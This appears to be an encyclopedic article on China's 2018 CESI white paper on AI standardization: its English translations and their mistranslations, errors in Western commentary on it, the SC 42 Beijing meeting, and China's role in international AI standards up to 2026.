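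According to the text reprinted in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), the governance committee wrote its ethical norms of September 2021 to carry out the 2017 plan and set out its own 2019 principles in more detail. The norms contain six basic requirements, including human well-being, privacy, responsibility and "controllable and trustworthy" AI, and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

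In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) describe a later series of binding regulations that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022. Those rules require companies to explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users turn off personalisation. They also ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. The rules give legal force to something like CESI's demands for transparency and supervised algorithms, though Xie, Ren and Zhou trace the regulations to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, not to the white paper.

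In April 2026, MIIT and nine other departments issued trial rules for AI ethics reviews. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces the rules to a 2022 policy on the ethics of science and technology and to general review measures from 2023.

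The rules name the people who must apply the ethical requirements, which CESI had not done in 2018. An organisation's own ethics committee, or a service centre that it hires, carries out the first review. China Electronics News lists three kinds of project that also need a review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
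- highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health.

The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee or service centre then makes the final decision. It must normally review the project again at least every six months. This process is stronger than CESI's general appeal to ethics, but it still relies heavily on organisations to judge their own work and cannot catch developers who hide theirs. In May 2026 MIIT began piloting the reviews in regions with national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

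## How English-language readers received it

CESI posted the white paper on its website on 24 January 2018, according to the notes to the full English version, and Synced covered it in English the next day as a document about standards. Synced's article gave the guiding body as the "Second Ministry of Industry", but China has no such ministry. The character 部 can mean a ministry or a department, and here it refers to SAC's Second Industrial Department.

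### The two translations

DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published English excerpts from the white paper on 20 June 2018. Jeffrey Ding translated them and Paul Triolo edited them. The excerpts cover only section 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, and section 3.4, on why standards matter, which together fill about five of the original's 98 pages.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, later published a translation of the whole paper by Etcetera Language Group, edited by Ben Murphy. CSET's notes give no date for the translation, but it was probably out by late 2021, because CSET's translation of the China Electronics Standardization Institute's 2021 edition links to it and uses an exchange rate from 29 September 2021.

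DigiChina's editors introduce their selection as "some of the most interesting parts" of the paper, which is fair, but the selection makes the paper look like a document about ethics. Roughly two-thirds of the translated text is about safety, ethics and privacy. The excerpts omit the list of 200 standards and the police face recognition system in the annex. Section 3.4, where CESI treats standards mainly as a tool of industrial competition, corrects the impression a little.

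Both translators' introductions also make the paper sound more official than it was. DigiChina attributes it to the "Standards Administration of China", and CSET calls it "government-issued", although CSET names CESI as the compiler in its notes. CSET was more careful with the 2021 edition, which it credits to a "state-run think tank".

### Choices that change the meaning

DigiChina mostly translates 安全 as "safety" in section 3.3, which fits the argument. But it also refers to the public's trust in AI's "security benefits" in a sentence where CESI is weighing the good AI might do against the harm. In one short paragraph of section 3.4, 安全 has to be translated as both "safety" and "security", because CESI's two examples are the "trolley problem" for self-driving cars (whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable) and the leaking of fingerprint data from Apple phones.

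The choice between "safety" and "security" matters most for Part F of the standards system. In their commentary on the paper, Ding and colleagues call this part "safety" and ethics, noting that "security" is also possible, while CSET's translation has "Security/ethics standards". CSET's choice fits the contents better, because the ten entries cover matters such as securing connected devices and cloud services. A reader who saw "safety" might expect standards for preventing accidents with AI, which Part F does not include.

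Another word, 管制, is easy to misread in an AI safety context. It usually means official control, as in gun control or air traffic control. CESI argues that traditional 管制 will not work on AI, and DigiChina's translation concludes that "another approach must be found to control AI technology". CESI was asking how governments could regulate a technology that anyone might build, and DigiChina translates the related word 管制者 in the next sentence as "regulators". In English, though, the quoted line could sound like a worry that people will lose control of an AI system.

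The second ethical principle, 责任原则, can be translated as the principle of "liability" or of "responsibility". DigiChina chose "liability", which suits the part about compensating people who are harmed but is a little narrow for the rest, since CESI also wants to hold developers to account in general. DigiChina translates the same character, 责, as "responsibility" in 权责一致, the rule under this principle, so English readers miss the connection between the two terms.

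DigiChina translates the name of that rule in two ways. The first is "equal rights and responsibility", which an English reader could mistake for a principle about equal rights between people. The later translation, "consistency of rights and responsibilities", is closer. The Chinese is also ambiguous, because 权 can be short for 权利 (rights) or 权力 (powers), which sound the same. With "powers", the rule would mean that whoever has power over others must answer for how they use it. With "rights", it is a bargain in which companies accept supervision and keep their trade secrets. CESI writes out 权利 in full two sentences later, so "rights" is correct.

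The full translation also contains small errors. In the preface, CESI writes that SAC and MIIT departments guided the early stage of the white paper (本白皮书前期). CSET's translators translated this as "Prior to this white paper", which places the guidance before the project began. They also gave the wrong document number for MIIT's three-year action plan.

### Why Beijing wanted a say

Ding and colleagues published their commentary on the same day as the excerpts. They argue that the Chinese government wanted to help write the world's rules for AI, including those on ethics, and that the white paper was one of its first steps.

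English-language commentators give several reasons for China's interest in AI standards besides patent royalties and its late arrival in internet governance. Common standards make it easier to pool data and connect systems, so companies get more value from AI. The commentators quote a popular Chinese saying that ranks companies that set standards first, those that develop technology second, and those that make products third. Tests for service robots or face recognition might prevent accidents that turn the public against the technology, and the State Council's 2017 plan for AI treats social stability as a goal. The government also wanted prestige, or what Chinese officials call the "right to speak" (话语权) in international bodies.

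The Chinese text supports this last point. In its final chapter, CESI recommends that China bring together its strongest companies, universities and institutes to work on international standards and so increase its 话语权 ("discourse power"). DigiChina's excerpts omit this passage.

One of the commentary's quotations is misleading, however. Ding and colleagues attribute to the white paper the view that standards were crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance". In the original, these words describe what the United States, the European Union and Japan were trying to do, although CESI's remarks about the "commanding heights" show that it had similar hopes for China.

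The three authors reason that Chinese companies' algorithms will affect people outside China, and that Chinese officials will therefore try to shape global standards on the ethics of algorithms. Their main worry is that, if the officials succeed, "government-driven technical organizations" may gain influence at the expense of the independent groups that take part in debates in North America and Europe.

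The worry is reasonable, since no independent civil society group helped compile the white paper. But "government-driven" describes CESI better than it describes the other contributors, most of which were companies. Tencent or IBM might resist a strict standard on algorithmic bias for commercial reasons, whatever the government wanted. This risk gets less attention in the commentary.

### The Beijing meeting

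The international AI subcommittee, SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. CESI's vice president Sun Wenlong led a large Chinese delegation, which presented the white paper there. Every company, university and institute that Ding and colleagues name in the delegation had helped compile the paper.

The meeting set up a working group on foundational standards and three study groups, on computational methods, trustworthiness, and use cases. Liu Yuli of CESI became convener of the computational methods group. Chinese representatives also proposed work on representing and compressing neural networks, the subject of one of the 31 standards CESI had listed as urgent. This is the clearest case of China using an idea from the white paper in its international proposals.

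Ding and colleagues call the meeting a "major win" for China's standards bodies. But they report that the American National Standards Institute had won a hotly contested election to run SC 42's secretariat, and they describe the choice of Beijing as host and of Wael Diab, a Huawei senior director, as chair as a "consolation of sorts". The secretariat arguably mattered more, because it helps guide the committee's work for years, while a host's role ends with the meeting.

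Ding and colleagues also consider SC 42's wide scope important. Its parent committee, JTC 1, planned to ask for the scope to include social issues such as algorithmic bias, which they thought could let China influence ethical norms. CESI had already listed "societal concerns" in January as one of four subjects for SC 42, along with foundations, computational methods and trustworthiness.

### Errors in the commentary

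Ding and colleagues report that the white paper lists 23 standards as urgently needed, but its table lists 31. They probably missed the last eight because row 23 is at the bottom of a page and the table continues on the next page. Those eight include every urgent standard for products and applications, such as smart homes and medical imaging, and the only one on security.

They also count four ethical principles, while CESI has two main principles and places transparency and the consistency of rights and responsibilities under the second. Their version puts a company's right to protect its trade secrets on the same level as human interests, while CESI includes that right in a rule about assigning responsibility.

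Another mistake exaggerates the paper's focus on privacy. According to the commentary, CESI wanted to change how neural networks represent and compress data "in order to preserve privacy". The relevant passage of the paper does not mention privacy. CESI's stated reasons are that users should be able to exchange data without depending on one platform, and that this protects their rights over the data.

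The most serious error is Ding and colleagues' claim that ISO and IEC were in the process of adopting 20 of the 200 listed standards. Those 20 are Chinese standards that adopt international ones. The table's column heading (采用标准号及采用程度) refers to the international standard that each Chinese standard adopts, and how closely. For example, China published a standard for fingerprint skeleton data in 2014 that is identical to an ISO/IEC standard from 2006. Fifteen of the 20 were already published in China, and the other five were in preparation.

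The 20 entries show China adopting international standards that others had already agreed, not ISO and IEC adopting Chinese ones. They are therefore not evidence that China was shaping international rules for biometrics before SC 42 first met. Countries often adopt international standards to make trade easier, so doing so was not a sign of weakness.

CESI does give one example of China influencing international standards. In 2017, China's information technology committee proposed an international standard for user interfaces that respond to people's emotions, and the relevant ISO/IEC subcommittee accepted it as a project. The correction doesn't affect the commentary's other evidence, such as Liu's post and the Chinese proposals in Beijing.

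### A later use of the paper

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, used the white paper in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) to argue that international standards could help countries manage the risks of AI. He feared that countries competing for AI companies might weaken their rules, and thought common standards could limit this. World Trade Organization rules favour the use of international standards, and multinational companies often prefer one set of rules everywhere.

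This plan needed the major powers to take part. Cihon quoted CESI's recommendation that China promote universal principles and standards for AI safety as evidence that it would. He quoted it accurately but attributed the position to "the Chinese government", when it was a research institute's advice to China. He had better support in CESI's 2017 agreement with the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to promote international standards. He also acknowledged that there was reason for doubt, because observers had argued that China's national standards for cloud computing and big data differed from international ones in order to help domestic companies.

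Cihon, who worked from a separate translation by Ding, also gives the figure 23, writing in his report that China's new standards group would coordinate "some 23 active" national projects. If he means the urgent standards, the number is too low and "active" is wrong, because CESI lists 31 and marks them all as planned. He also says the projects focus on areas including biometrics and language processing, but the urgent list has no entries under either heading.

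His report also suggests that Chinese influence was not the only reason independent civil society voices might be missing from SC 42, since some organisations that could have taken part had not yet tried. According to Cihon, the leading AI research organisations that shared his concerns about risk were "conspicuously absent" from international standards work. He urged them to join, and suggested that the Partnership on AI, one of the groups missing from the white paper, become an official liaison to standards committees.

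### China's role by 2026

SC 42 had issued only eight documents as of 2021. Longterm Wiki's undated entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 41 published standards and 48 in development, with the American institute still as secretariat.

China's part has grown too. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a statement by the State Administration for Market Regulation, the ministry-level body to which SAC belongs. The 78 consist of 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries. The Chinese account in 付 (2026), *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, describes China as leading the development of only the 29 and "coordinating and promoting" (统筹推动) the 49. Neither number is a count of China's work in SC 42, and both include standards still in development. The 49 also cover committees on subjects such as smart cities and manufacturing.

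The split between the two groups fits Ding and colleagues' prediction that China would contribute most to standards for products and applications, where its companies had the most experience. But the 29 foundational standards also cover data governance, security and trustworthiness, which are closer to the ethical questions that worried the researchers. China has worked with other countries on a proposed guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes.

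The best example of influence abroad is ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality for AI whose development China led. 付 reports that CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, said "relevant EU institutions" had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules. Fan did not name the institutions, and a technical reference may carry much less weight than a legal requirement. Even so, this is the kind of influence that the commentary wrongly attributed to the 20 biometric and robot standards.

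Chinese experts are also prominent in SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1. At its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, 29 of the more than 100 delegates were Chinese, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. Fan led them. SESEC credits China with promoting a new group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. JTC 1 asked the group only to study the subject and report back by May 2026.

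The United States kept much of the formal leadership. At the same meeting, JTC 1 chose Laura Lindsay as its next chair for 2027 to 2029, subject to approval by ISO and IEC. She is from the United States, according to JTC 1's *2025 Q4 Newsletter* (2026).

There is less evidence on whether Chinese influence has pushed out civil society. The regulator said it had organised leading companies and research institutions to work on the 29 foundational standards, much the same mix of organisations as in the white paper. This suggests independent groups still have little part in China's own contributions. It does not suggest they have lost their place in other countries' delegations.
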